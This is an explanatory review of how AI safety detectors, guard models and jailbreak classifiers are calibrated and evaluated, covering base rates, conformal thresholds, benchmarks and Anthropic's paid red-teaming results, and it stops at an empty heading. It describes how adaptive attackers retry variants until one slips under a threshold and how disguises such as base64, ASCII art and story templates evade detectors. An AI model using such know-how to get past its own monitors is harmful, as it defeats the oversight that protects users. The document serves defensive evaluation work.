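Guo and colleagues found that the large neural networks of their day were overconfident, and that a simple correction, temperature scaling, usually helped most. The score for a logit *z* becomes σ(*z*/*T*), and the developer picks the temperature *T* that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on labelled examples held back from training. A logit of 6 gives a score of 0.998 without scaling and 0.73 with *T* = 6. For one 110-layer image classifier, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

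Only some large networks are overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that some of the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated. The language models that *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested as content moderators were overconfident, and correcting them took fitted temperatures of roughly 6 to 8.

Because a temperature never moves a score across 0.5, an attack that the detector missed at that threshold is still a miss, though a less confident one. Temperature scaling can't fix detector A either. Raising *T* pulls the scores of harmless conversations down from 0.85 towards 0.5 but never below it, and even in the limit, where every score is 0.5, the ECE is 0.40. Platt scaling, the older method from which temperature scaling derives, also adds a constant to the logit, which could move A's harmless conversations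 below 0.5 while keeping its attacks above.

A language model choosing between two answers may also favour one whatever the input, because of the wording or examples in its instructions. Contextual calibration corrects for this bias. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured the bias by replacing the input with "N/A", which contains nothing to judge. In one test of whether texts were positive or negative, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A". The correction divides each answer's probability by the probability that answer got for "N/A", and it needs no labelled examples.

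Liu and colleagues applied this to guard models, using a single space as the empty input. Llama Guard rated the space 75.5% safe and 24.5% unsafe. If it rates a real prompt 60% safe and 40% unsafe, dividing each score by the corresponding score for the space gives 0.60 / 0.755 = 0.79 for safe and 0.40 / 0.245 = 1.63 for unsafe. Rescaled to add up to 1, the unsafe score is 67%, so the verdict changes from safe to unsafe.

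Contextual calibration assumes that an empty input should score 50/50. That is reasonable for film reviews, but a blank message to a chatbot is safe, so a guard model that rates it safe may be right. WildGuard rated a space 99.5% safe. Correcting for that multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, which raises a 1% "unsafe" score to 67%. The method raised WildGuard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts from 14.4% to 24.1%, although it slightly reduced the error for the other five guard models that Liu and colleagues tested on prompts.

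*Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that an "N/A" input can introduce its own bias, and estimates the model's bias from a batch of real, unlabelled inputs instead. But nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, so the average "unsafe" score should be low, and this method would correct that low average as if it were bias.

Zhao and colleagues use "calibration" for a correction they compare to zeroing a weighing scale, and they note that its goal differs from matching scores to frequencies. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic use the word for setting a threshold at a chosen flag rate. A developer who reports having "calibrated" a detector may have done any of these three things.

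### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a well-calibrated detector can give mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a million conversations include 100 attacks, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 attacks and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Of those 1,090 flags, 8% are attacks. This share is called precision, and Bayes' theorem gives it for any mix of traffic:

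precision = *π* × *TPR* / (*π* × *TPR* + (1 − *π*) × *FPR*),

where *π* is the share of attacks in the traffic (the base rate), *TPR* the detection rate and *FPR* the false-positive rate.

| Attacks in a million conversations | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 100 | 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
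| 100 | 90% | 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 500,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |

Halving the false-positive rate nearly doubles precision, while catching every attack barely improves it. The original detector's flags are 99.9% correct on a test set that is half attacks, because attacks make up a larger share of the data.

This is an old problem in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small network that logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. Even a system that caught every intrusion could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention long before half the alarms were false.

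Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens to flagged conversations. A flagged conversation is about 800 times as likely to be an attack as one picked at random, which is a good reason for a second check, but an 8% chance is a poor reason to close an account. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would also flag 81 of the 90 attacks and about one of the 1,000 harmless conversations. Real detectors tend to make mistakes on the same conversations, so the gain would be smaller.

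The base rate also changes what a calibrated score means. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the conversations are attacks. A score of 0.9 then means the odds of an attack are 9 to 1. In the million conversations, the odds before scoring are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of 0.09%. This assumes that attacks and harmless conversations each look as they did in the test and only their proportions differ. Correcting for the new proportions means subtracting about 9.2 from every logit. Temperature scaling cannot do this because it only divides the logits.

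Published calibration figures therefore apply to a particular mix of data. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested detectors of prompt injection, in which text that an AI system reads contains instructions meant to redirect it. Their test items were 88.2% attacks, and they warn against applying the calibration results to ordinary traffic. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) recalculated precision, the share of flagged items that are attacks, for several base rates of attack. One detector's precision would be 89.3% if one item in ten were an attack, 43.1% if one in a hundred were, and 7.0% if one in a thousand were.

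Precision depends on the kind of harmless items a detector sees as well as on the base rate, because some are much easier to mistake for attacks than others. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of those chosen to be difficult. A company whose customers work in computer security would probably see more of the difficult kind and so get lower precision from the same product.

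### Conformal thresholds

An operator who only wants to catch a fixed share of attacks doesn't need calibrated probabilities. They can use conformal methods to set a threshold that is guaranteed to meet that target, however good or bad the detector is.

*Conf-Guard* does this for multi-turn conversations. The operator collects *n* attack conversations that were not used to build the detector and records the highest score each one reaches by the turn when the jailbreak happens. To catch a share *γ* of attacks, the threshold must be low enough to catch at least (*n* + 1) × *γ* of the collected attacks. With 99 attacks and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th-highest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

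If a new attack comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it scores at or above the threshold, so the detector has at least a 90% chance of catching it. The argument depends only on the order of the scores, so it applies equally to detector A and a calibrated detector.

The guarantee covers only missed attacks, so an operator could meet it by blocking every conversation, and a poor detector will meet it by blocking many harmless users. With too few example attacks, blocking everything is the only option. A 95% target requires at least 19 examples, because with 18 the detector would have to catch 18.05 of them. The 90% is an average over all the attacks in the pool, so a technique that accounts for a tenth of them could get through every time without breaking the guarantee.

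Operators can cap false alarms by using harmless conversations to set the threshold. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi uses harmless paraphrases of each prompt to set a separate threshold for it. The stricter thresholds reduced false alarms on five commercial and open detectors, but detection rates on a set of jailbreaks fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

All of these guarantees rest on exchangeability. Conversations are exchangeable if changing their order leaves their joint probability the same. In other words, someone given all 100 conversations in a shuffled pile could not tell which was the new one. *Conf-Guard* gives the example of a developer who picks attackers at random from a fixed pool and asks each to do their best. The attackers can change tactics between messages because the assumption applies to whole conversations, not individual messages.

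Ordinary users can break the assumption by writing differently from the examples. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. One detector then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the model it protected.

### What changes when the attacker adapts

An attacker who can see which attempts get blocked breaks exchangeability more thoroughly. Suppose a detector stops 90% of the variants an attacker can write, and the attacker keeps trying until one gets through. If the variants succeed or fail independently, this takes ten tries on average, and 22 tries are enough nine times out of ten. The attacker then uses the successful variant from then on, and the detector never catches it, even though the attacker wrote it the same way as the blocked ones.

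If this conversation were shuffled in with the 99 calibration attacks, it would be easy to pick out, because it was included for scoring below the threshold, while the operator chose the calibration attacks without regard to their scores. Hiring testers who adapt just as skilfully doesn't fully solve the problem. The operator computes the threshold from the testers' finished attacks, so only the real attacker can adapt to it. If the operator runs a second round of testing against the new threshold and then resets it, the next attacker again faces a threshold that no tester has seen.

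Attackers can also switch to a technique that the calibration set lacks. *Conf-Guard* tested this by setting thresholds on some attack strategies and measuring detection on others. The target held in most cases but not all. The unfamiliar attacks came from an automated attacker working through known strategies, so the result is weak evidence of how the thresholds would perform against someone probing the detector for gaps. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested only published attacks and left out adaptive ones.

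Conformal methods can at least help an operator notice that attacks have changed. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, measure how far a new attack prompt lies from each known source of attacks, using the protected model's internal activations. The conformal p-value for source *k* is

*p*(*k*) = (1 + number of calibration prompts from *k* at least as far from *k* as the new one) / (*n*(*k*) + 1),

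where *n*(*k*) is the number of calibration prompts from that source. If 4 of 99 are at least as far away, the p-value is 0.05. One unusual prompt proves little, so their detector averages the evidence over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm only if every known source fits badly for three steps in a row. It detected 45.8% of unseen sources, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%.

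### Intervals for rare events

If testers find no successful jailbreaks, they can only put an upper limit on the success rate. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% confidence limit of roughly 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of medical treatments, recommends this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30. The limit is about 1% after 300 tries without a success and about 0.1% after 3,000. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*.

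The same rule applies to false positives. If a detector flags none of 500 harmless test conversations, that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 0.6%. In the million conversations above, a rate of 0.6% would mean about 6,000 false alarms and a precision of 1.5%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 harmless conversations with no flags.

The rule requires independent attempts, which makes them hard to count. If ten testers make 300 attempts each and all fail, the rule puts an upper limit of 0.1% on the success rate for 3,000 attempts. But each tester's attempts probably build on one another, and if each tester counts as a single trial, ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per tester. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on AI coding agents, treats an adaptive attack of several steps as one trial with a fixed budget.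 It also warns about intervals computed by resampling the test results. If every result is a failure, every resample will contain only failures, and the interval will be a single point at zero.

More attempts cannot make up for testing the wrong attacks. If 3,000 attempts with old templates all fail, the result limits how often those templates are likely to work, but not how often other attacks might. Similarly, a paid red-team exercise measures how well attackers do with a particular level of skill, access and time.

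### From a test result to an overall judgement

An assessor cannot simply treat the 95% from a statistical interval as a degree of belief that the true rate is below the limit. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a test this clean would happen less than 5% of the time. How likely the true rate is to be below the limit also depends on what the assessor believed before the test. The interval is calculated on the assumption that the testers resembled real attackers and that the judge recognised successful jailbreaks, so the assessor must also decide whether both were true.

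Doubts about each part of an argument add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of an argument that an AI system would not give cyberattackers significant help, which had seven components that all had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If an assessor had only 95% confidence in one component, the other six would have to be certain. Barrett and colleagues doubt that assessors can reach 99.3% confidence on questions about the future. The requirement could be lower if several lines of argument supported the same claim, because the claim could survive if one of them failed.

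## Benchmark experiments on whether detector confidence can be trusted

Researchers have measured the calibration of guard models since 2024 and found that the models' confidence scores are mostly poor estimates of how likely a classification is to be correct. Other experiments suggest this is because many detectors respond to words and formats that often accompany harm, so changes in wording raise or lower their confidence even when the meaning stays the same.

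### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

Liu and colleagues ran the first broad study in October 2024. They computed the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine open guard models on twelve public collections of labelled prompts and responses. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts (14.4%) and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses (11.4%), while the highest averages were about 28%. Most of the models were overconfident, though MD-Judge and NVIDIA's two Aegis models were not. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90–100% confidence but were wrong far more often than that implies.

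The prompt averages can be misleading because two of the seven collections behind them contain only harmful prompts. A guard model that answered "unsafe" to everything with full confidence would have an ECE of zero on those two. The table gives each model's published average, its average over the five collections that also include harmless prompts, and its results on HarmBench's harmful requests with and without jailbreaks.

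| Guard model | ECE, all seven prompt sets | ECE, five mixed sets | ECE, HarmBench, plain requests | ECE, HarmBench, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 19.7% | 68.1% | 69.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 20.7% | 30.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 19.2% | 8.8% | 46.2% |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7% | 19.7% | 50.5% | 40.4% |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0% | 15.5% | 59.4% | 54.4% |
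| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.1% | 6.3% | 34.9% |

Llama Guard's published average improved greatly over three versions, but nearly all of the gain came from the two all-harmful collections, and results on the mixed sets hardly changed. The newer versions probably gained by missing fewer harmful prompts, which is useful but doesn't make a score of 0.9 more trustworthy on mixed traffic.

Four of the six models were worse calibrated on jailbreaks than on plain requests, and Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were much worse. The two Aegis models were slightly better calibrated on jailbreaks. The two HarmBench collections contain different requests, so the jailbreak wording may not account for the whole difference.

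WildGuard's ECE on the jailbreak prompts is also hard to reconcile with its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision. Its F1 of 92.8% means that at least 86.6% of its verdicts were right, so overconfidence could account for an ECE of at most 13.4%. Either WildGuard was often right with low confidence, although it is usually overconfident, or one of the two figures is wrong.

Guard models were better calibrated when they judged the responses to jailbreaks, with calibration errors of 12.1% to 30.8%. But the error varied with the model that wrote the response. Llama Guard's was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. Some of that spread is noise, because Liu and colleagues had only 33 to 69 responses per model and sorted them into 15 bins. With so few responses in each bin, even a perfectly calibrated detector would show a sizeable error.

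### What the corrections repaired

Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the scores without retraining the guard models. For temperature scaling, they chose each model's temperature using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts. Llama Guard's error on XSTest fell from 20.5% to 9.4%, but the same temperature did little for the plain HarmBench requests, where error fell only from 68.1% to 66.7%.

Temperature scaling helped eight of the nine guard models on responses, by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. MD-Judge, which had not been overconfident before scaling, got worse, going from 11.4% to 14.5%.

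Contextual calibration, which corrects for a model's output on an empty input, appeared to work better on jailbreak prompts, cutting the average error of the six prompt classifiers from 50.8% to 43.9%. But the results for individual models suggest that this gain came simply from pushing scores towards "unsafe". Five of the six rated a blank input as mostly safe, so the correction pushed their scores in that direction, and all five improved. Aegis Defensive rated the blank input as mostly unsafe, so the correction pushed its scores the other way, and its error rose from 40.4% to 54.5%.

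Pushing a detector towards "unsafe" will look like better calibration on any collection made up mostly of attacks. Contextual calibration cut WildGuard's error to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two all-harmful collections, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set, where 69% of prompts are harmless. An operator whose traffic is nearly all harmless should expect a result closer to the one on OpenAI's set.

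### Newer guard models and judges

Some guard models from 2026 are better calibrated. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report an ECE of 8.75% for their LLaDA-Guard, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, a strong guard model from Alibaba. LLaDA-Guard doesn't predict the word "unsafe". It hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, once on the assumption that the text is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe:

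*s* = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe).

The sigmoid of *s* is the detector's probability that the text is unsafe. This design makes the model account for every word it judges, which Lek and colleagues credit for the lower error. The conversion assumes harmful and harmless texts are equally common, so the probability would still need correcting for real traffic, where attacks are rare.

A low average error can also hide the mistakes that matter most. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt injection detectors, cites earlier work showing that a pooled ECE doesn't show where in the score range the errors lie. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 conversations at 0.02 each, and 50 of them are attacks that use a new technique. The detector misses all 50 attacks with 98% confidence, but its ECE is only 3%, because it predicted an attack rate of 2% and the actual rate was 5%.

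The automated judges that classify whether a jailbreak succeeded also produce confidence scores. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) tested twelve models and re-checked a tenth of the replies that an automated judge had scored, about 80 per model. It measured agreement between the judge and the re-check with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The judge's average confidence on a model's replies correlated only weakly with kappa (0.31). With twelve data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from mildly negative to strongly positive.

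The study found a much clearer correlation between kappa and the attack success rate (−0.96). Kappa fell as the success rate rose because the small models that were jailbroken most often also wrote the most unclear replies. The judge was therefore least reliable on the models with the highest reported success rates, and its confidence was little or no help in detecting this. Model size could explain part of the correlation, since the most vulnerable models were also the smallest.

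### Harmless prompts reworded

If a detector's confidence reflects the meaning of a prompt, paraphrasing the prompt should hardly change that confidence. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models' scores vary across paraphrases, and that training the models to score paraphrases consistently also improved their calibration.

Punjabi tested how the variation affects false alarms. He or she gave paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts to five classifiers: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. The prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections designed to provoke mistaken refusals. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases.

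Those rates would be far too high for ordinary use, but other tests of some of the same products found much lower ones. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts and OpenAI Moderation flagged 2.2%. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a Llama Guard model rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. Much of the difference comes from which harmless prompts each test uses. XSTest's safe prompts were written to share vocabulary with unsafe ones, which few everyday requests do.

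Punjabi's conformal thresholds lowered the false-positive rate to 11–23%, but they also lowered detection on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 detected 42% of the requests, and the other four classifiers detected 10–14%.

For those four, the new detection rate is no higher than the new false-positive rate. A detector that flagged 12% of all prompts at random would do about as well. Taken at face value, the result means that the jailbreaks these four used to catch had scores that harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts also reach. No threshold can separate two groups whose scores overlap that much. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies conformal thresholds to phishing emails, likewise guarantees a false-positive rate but not a detection rate.

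A more charitable explanation depends on how a jailbreak's threshold is set. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among nine rewordings of the same prompt. A prompt that is no different from its rewordings will score above all nine only one time in ten. If harmful requests are compared with their own rewordings in this way, a detector that recognises all ten versions equally well will still flag only about 10% of the requests. In that case, the low figure would be a poor measure of recognition. Punjabi does treat about 10% as a structural floor, and takes Llama Guard 4's 42% as a sign that it has learned to ignore rewording. Llama Guard 3 and NemoGuard, which also derive from Meta's Llama models, showed the same pattern.

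The experiment is strong evidence that default thresholds don't give a predictable false-positive rate, but weaker evidence that the detectors cannot recognise attacks. The effective sample size is smaller than the number of paraphrases because rewordings of one prompt are not independent tests.

### Forecasting an unsafe reply

Most guard models label text that already exists. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, instead trained a detector to estimate the probability that a reply will turn out unsafe after seeing only its first few tokens. They produced the training targets in three steps:

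1. A language model writes the first 5 to 15 tokens of a reply.
2. From that point, it finishes the reply 16 separate times, with random sampling.
3. A judge model called CalibEval marks each version safe or unsafe, and the target is the share marked unsafe.

If 12 of the 16 versions are unsafe, the target is 0.75. ProbGuard learns to predict this target from the prompt and the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step so far. It doesn't need access to the protected model's internal activations, so one detector can serve several models.

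ProbGuard should give 0.5 to a harmless opening that leads to harm half the time, a forecast that Anthropic's activation probe does not make. ProbGuard's target also has a clear meaning for a single conversation. A target of 0.75 means that the conversation would lead to harm 75% of the time if this model continued it from this point, whether attacks make up half of traffic or one conversation in a million.

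ProbGuard matched its targets well. For replies from the open model Qwen3-8B on one set of prompts, its ECE was 2.5%, against 9.8% for the best of 13 rival methods. Across three models and three sets of prompts, it had the lowest error in 17 of 18 comparisons. But the rivals were at a disadvantage, because Huang and colleagues scored them on a forecast that most of them, including Llama Guard 3, were not trained to make. Those methods classify whether the text so far is unsafe.

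The probabilities also depend on CalibEval's standard for "unsafe". On a labelled set of responses, CalibEval marked 5.8% of the safe ones as unsafe, while GPT-5 marked 41.4%. This gap probably reflects different standards as well as different skill. A ProbGuard score of 0.75 therefore means a 75% chance that CalibEval would mark a response unsafe, and another judge might give a very different number. The targets are also imprecise. With 16 samples and a true probability of 0.5, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points.

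Huang and colleagues also used ProbGuard to stop replies after ten tokens. They ran six published jailbreak methods on 200 harmful requests to Qwen3-8B. The attacks succeeded about 46% of the time with no defence, 2.42% with Llama Guard 3 and 0.75% with ProbGuard. But every request was harmful, so a detector that stopped every reply would have scored 0%. To show that ProbGuard's early forecasts are useful, the test would also need harmless prompts, and ideally attackers who know ProbGuard is in use.

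*PGuard* (2026) is a newer detector that also scores replies as the model writes them. Of the unsafe replies it catches, it flags 86.3% within the first tenth of the reply. This figure excludes unsafe replies that the detector misses.

### Wording or harm?

A detector can be accurate on a benchmark by detecting harm or by detecting words and formats that happen to accompany harm in that benchmark. Researchers can tell which by changing either the harmfulness of a prompt or its wording and format, while keeping the other fixed.

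Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard on very short prompts. Its probability of "safe" was 75.5% for a blank prompt but only 18.2% for the single word "unsafe", which contains no request. They also replaced model responses with a blank space and asked Llama Guard 3 to judge only the response. Its average probability of "safe" was 62.9% when the prompt was safe and 16.4% when the prompt was unsafe. A blank response can't be harmful, so the guard model was evidently judging the prompt.

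Lek and colleagues found a similar effect with a request for a fictional character's credit card details. They revealed the prompt word by word, and several guard models became highly confident that it was unsafe when "credit card details" appeared. Moving that phrase within the sentence could reverse the verdict, even though the request was the same.

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) report the largest reversal. At each token of a prompt, they took the activations of a middle layer of the protected model and converted them into a rough prediction of the next token. They then computed the entropy of that prediction, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. Their score is the share of steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma.

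The score needs no training beyond a choice of direction for each model. It separated three sets of harmful prompts from two sets of ordinary harmless ones with an average AUROC of 0.941 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.941 on Qwen3-8B and 0.759 on Gemma-7b. When Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with harmless ones from JailbreakBench, which are designed to resemble harmful requests, the averages fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436.

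The AUROC of 0.348 is below the 0.5 expected from chance, so the score is misleading on these prompts. A harmless prompt gets a more suspicious score than a harmful one about 65% of the time. In the worst pairing on Llama, the AUROC was 0.09. The score must be tracking some feature of the text other than harm, and the JailbreakBench prompts have more of it than the harmful ones. That feature could be sentence structure or prompt length. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is composed, and they leave comparisons with simple measures such as length to future work.

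Nikolenko and colleagues argue that the drop should count as a diagnosis and not a failure, because ordinary users seldom write prompts like JailbreakBench's. That is reasonable for an average user, but a detector's false alarms affect the users who do write such prompts. The study also provides less evidence about jailbreaks than its title suggests, because its positive examples come from collections of harmful requests and the researchers did not check whether any prompt got a model to comply.

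### Detectors that miss the plain question

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, varied wording and harm separately. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plainly worded prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions made with story templates, encodings and an automated attacker. In early 2025 they tested five specialised products and six general-purpose models. They asked the general-purpose models simply to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign.

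| Detector | Harmful, in jailbreak form: flagged | Harmful, plain: flagged | Harmless, plain: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |

(The published summary appears to have the headings of the first two columns of figures swapped. The order here agrees with its breakdown of plain requests by type of harm.)

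LLM Guard flagged four in five harmful requests written as jailbreaks, but almost none of the same kind of request asked plainly. That alone is not a fault in a jailbreak detector, which under OpenAI's definition of a jailbreak should ignore a plain question about bombs. Two other results are more damaging. According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post about the benchmark, specialised products flagged requests in jailbreak templates even when the request was for a hot chocolate recipe. LLM Guard also caught none of the requests disguised in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, though a jailbreak detector should catch these. It seems to have learned to recognise certain known templates rather than harm or jailbreaks in general.

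The benchmark's overall score partly hides this because half of the weight goes to avoiding false alarms on plain harmless prompts and a quarter to each of the two detection rates. LLM Guard scores 0.70 out of 1, although it misses almost all plain harmful questions, and a detector that never flagged anything would score 0.50.

One reader of the blog post defended detectors that look for jailbreak wording, arguing that flagging a disguised hot chocolate recipe does little damage because ordinary users don't write jailbreaks. If the protected model already refuses plain harmful questions, the detector only has to catch the disguised ones. The reader thought this adequate against unsophisticated attackers but poor against skilled ones, who can invent new disguises. A reply pointed out that fiction writers use elaborate framings innocently.

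The defence also depends on the protected model refusing reliably, and the BELLS results cast doubt on that. Mariaccia and colleagues asked models whether prompts were harmful and separately gave them the same prompts to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour contradicted its own classification on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. These figures include refusals of prompts the model had called harmless, so the models answered harmful prompts less often than the figures suggest.

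### General-purpose models as detectors

GPT-4 had the best overall score in BELLS, and all six general-purpose models beat all five specialised products. Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting misuse takes general ability, because a detector must understand a request to judge it. NeMo, the best of the products, was GPT-3.5 with elaborate instructions.

The comparison had two weaknesses. GPT-4 did the first pass of labelling the prompts, which may have given it an advantage. The plain harmless prompts were also very easy, such as asking what to do about a snake bite. Another reader of the blog post objected that they would not show whether general-purpose models are too quick to see harm. The same reader noted that having a model check its own traffic roughly doubles the computation. A suggestion in reply was to use a smaller model as the monitor, which would add an estimated 10%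 or so to the computation, but nobody had tested this.

BELLS-O, the June 2026 successor by Waibl and colleagues, changes part of the conclusion because specialised guard models have caught up with general-purpose models on plainly worded requests. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B detected 94.9% of the harmful requests and raised no false alarms on 300 harmless ones, so its actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 1%. The best general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, detected 93.5% with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, and took almost four times as long per prompt.

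The general-purpose models still led on jailbreaks, mainly because they wrongly flagged fewer harmless requests that used jailbreak wording. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% of the harmful requests and flagged 12.5% of the harmless ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 77.7% and flagged 14.4%. Newer models improved mostly by raising fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught almost the same share of harmful requests as Sonnet 4.6 but flagged 25.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.2 caught more harmful requests than GPT-5.4, at 90.5%, but flagged 15.9% of the harmless ones.

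General-purpose models did not cope well with every change of format. When Waibl and colleagues wrote requests as ASCII art, with each letter drawn in keyboard characters, the median general-purpose model detected 10.1% of the harmful ones. The median specialised detector caught 43.1%, but the two with high detection rates also flagged most of the harmless ASCII art. Two specialised products beat every general-purpose model at detecting prompt injection, but the comparison was uneven because the general-purpose models were told to look for harm, not injection.

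Surface cues can also mislead the people who build a benchmark. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model used as a detector scored about 97%, well ahead of the others. Waibl and colleagues had used another Mistral model to write some of the harmful prompts, and they suspected that the detector was responding to that model's style. After they had a different model paraphrase those prompts, the detector's score fell to 94%, while the other detectors' scores changed little.

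Comparisons from the autumn of 2026 don't settle which guard model is best. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), written by the developers of one of the fifteen guard models it tested, ranks Llama Guard 4 below the older and smaller Llama Guard 3 8B, and both below several newer models. Yet Llama Guard 4 held up best of the five classifiers in Punjabi's paraphrase test. These rankings are also based on yes-or-no verdicts. For BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues measured detection, false alarms, speed and cost for 33 systems, but not calibration. An operator can therefore learn from it which detector is right most often, but not how much more to trust a score of 0.95 than one of 0.7.

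## Evidence from deployed systems: live traffic and paid red-teaming

A company that runs a detector on a live service can measure how often the detector interrupts real users and how well it resists people paid to break it, neither of which can be measured with benchmarks. Live traffic is unlabeled, so the company can count flags but not mistakes. Paid attackers produce confirmed successes, but usually so few that chance has a large effect on the total.

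### Four systems and 21 successful attacks

Cunningham and colleagues report both measurements for four versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The versions range from the original, which used separate classifiers for prompts and responses, to the production system, which starts with an activation probe.

Anthropic offered outside testers rewards for a jailbreak that would get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. A language model checked each answer against a list of key details, and an answer passed if it included at least half as many of them as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that passed on at least six of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

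| System | Protected model | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries (95% interval) | Live traffic flagged | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% | 27.8 |
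| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

(Cunningham and colleagues give the rates without intervals. The intervals here use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events.)

Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest system passed on all eight questions, and the testers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier passed on all eight, after 100 hours. No attack in the paid programme passed on all eight against the cascade or the production system.

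Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no tester found a universal jailbreak for the production system, but this depends on how many questions a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Their general definition requires only a majority, and the one high-risk attack on that system met it by working on at least six of the eight questions.

Getting past a detector doesn't guarantee a useful answer, since disguising a request tends to make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises of the kind that had got past the oldest system to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a disguise, 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. The gap between the two disguises worried them because it suggests that attackers could find others that impair the model even less.

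### How much one success in 198,000 queries can prove

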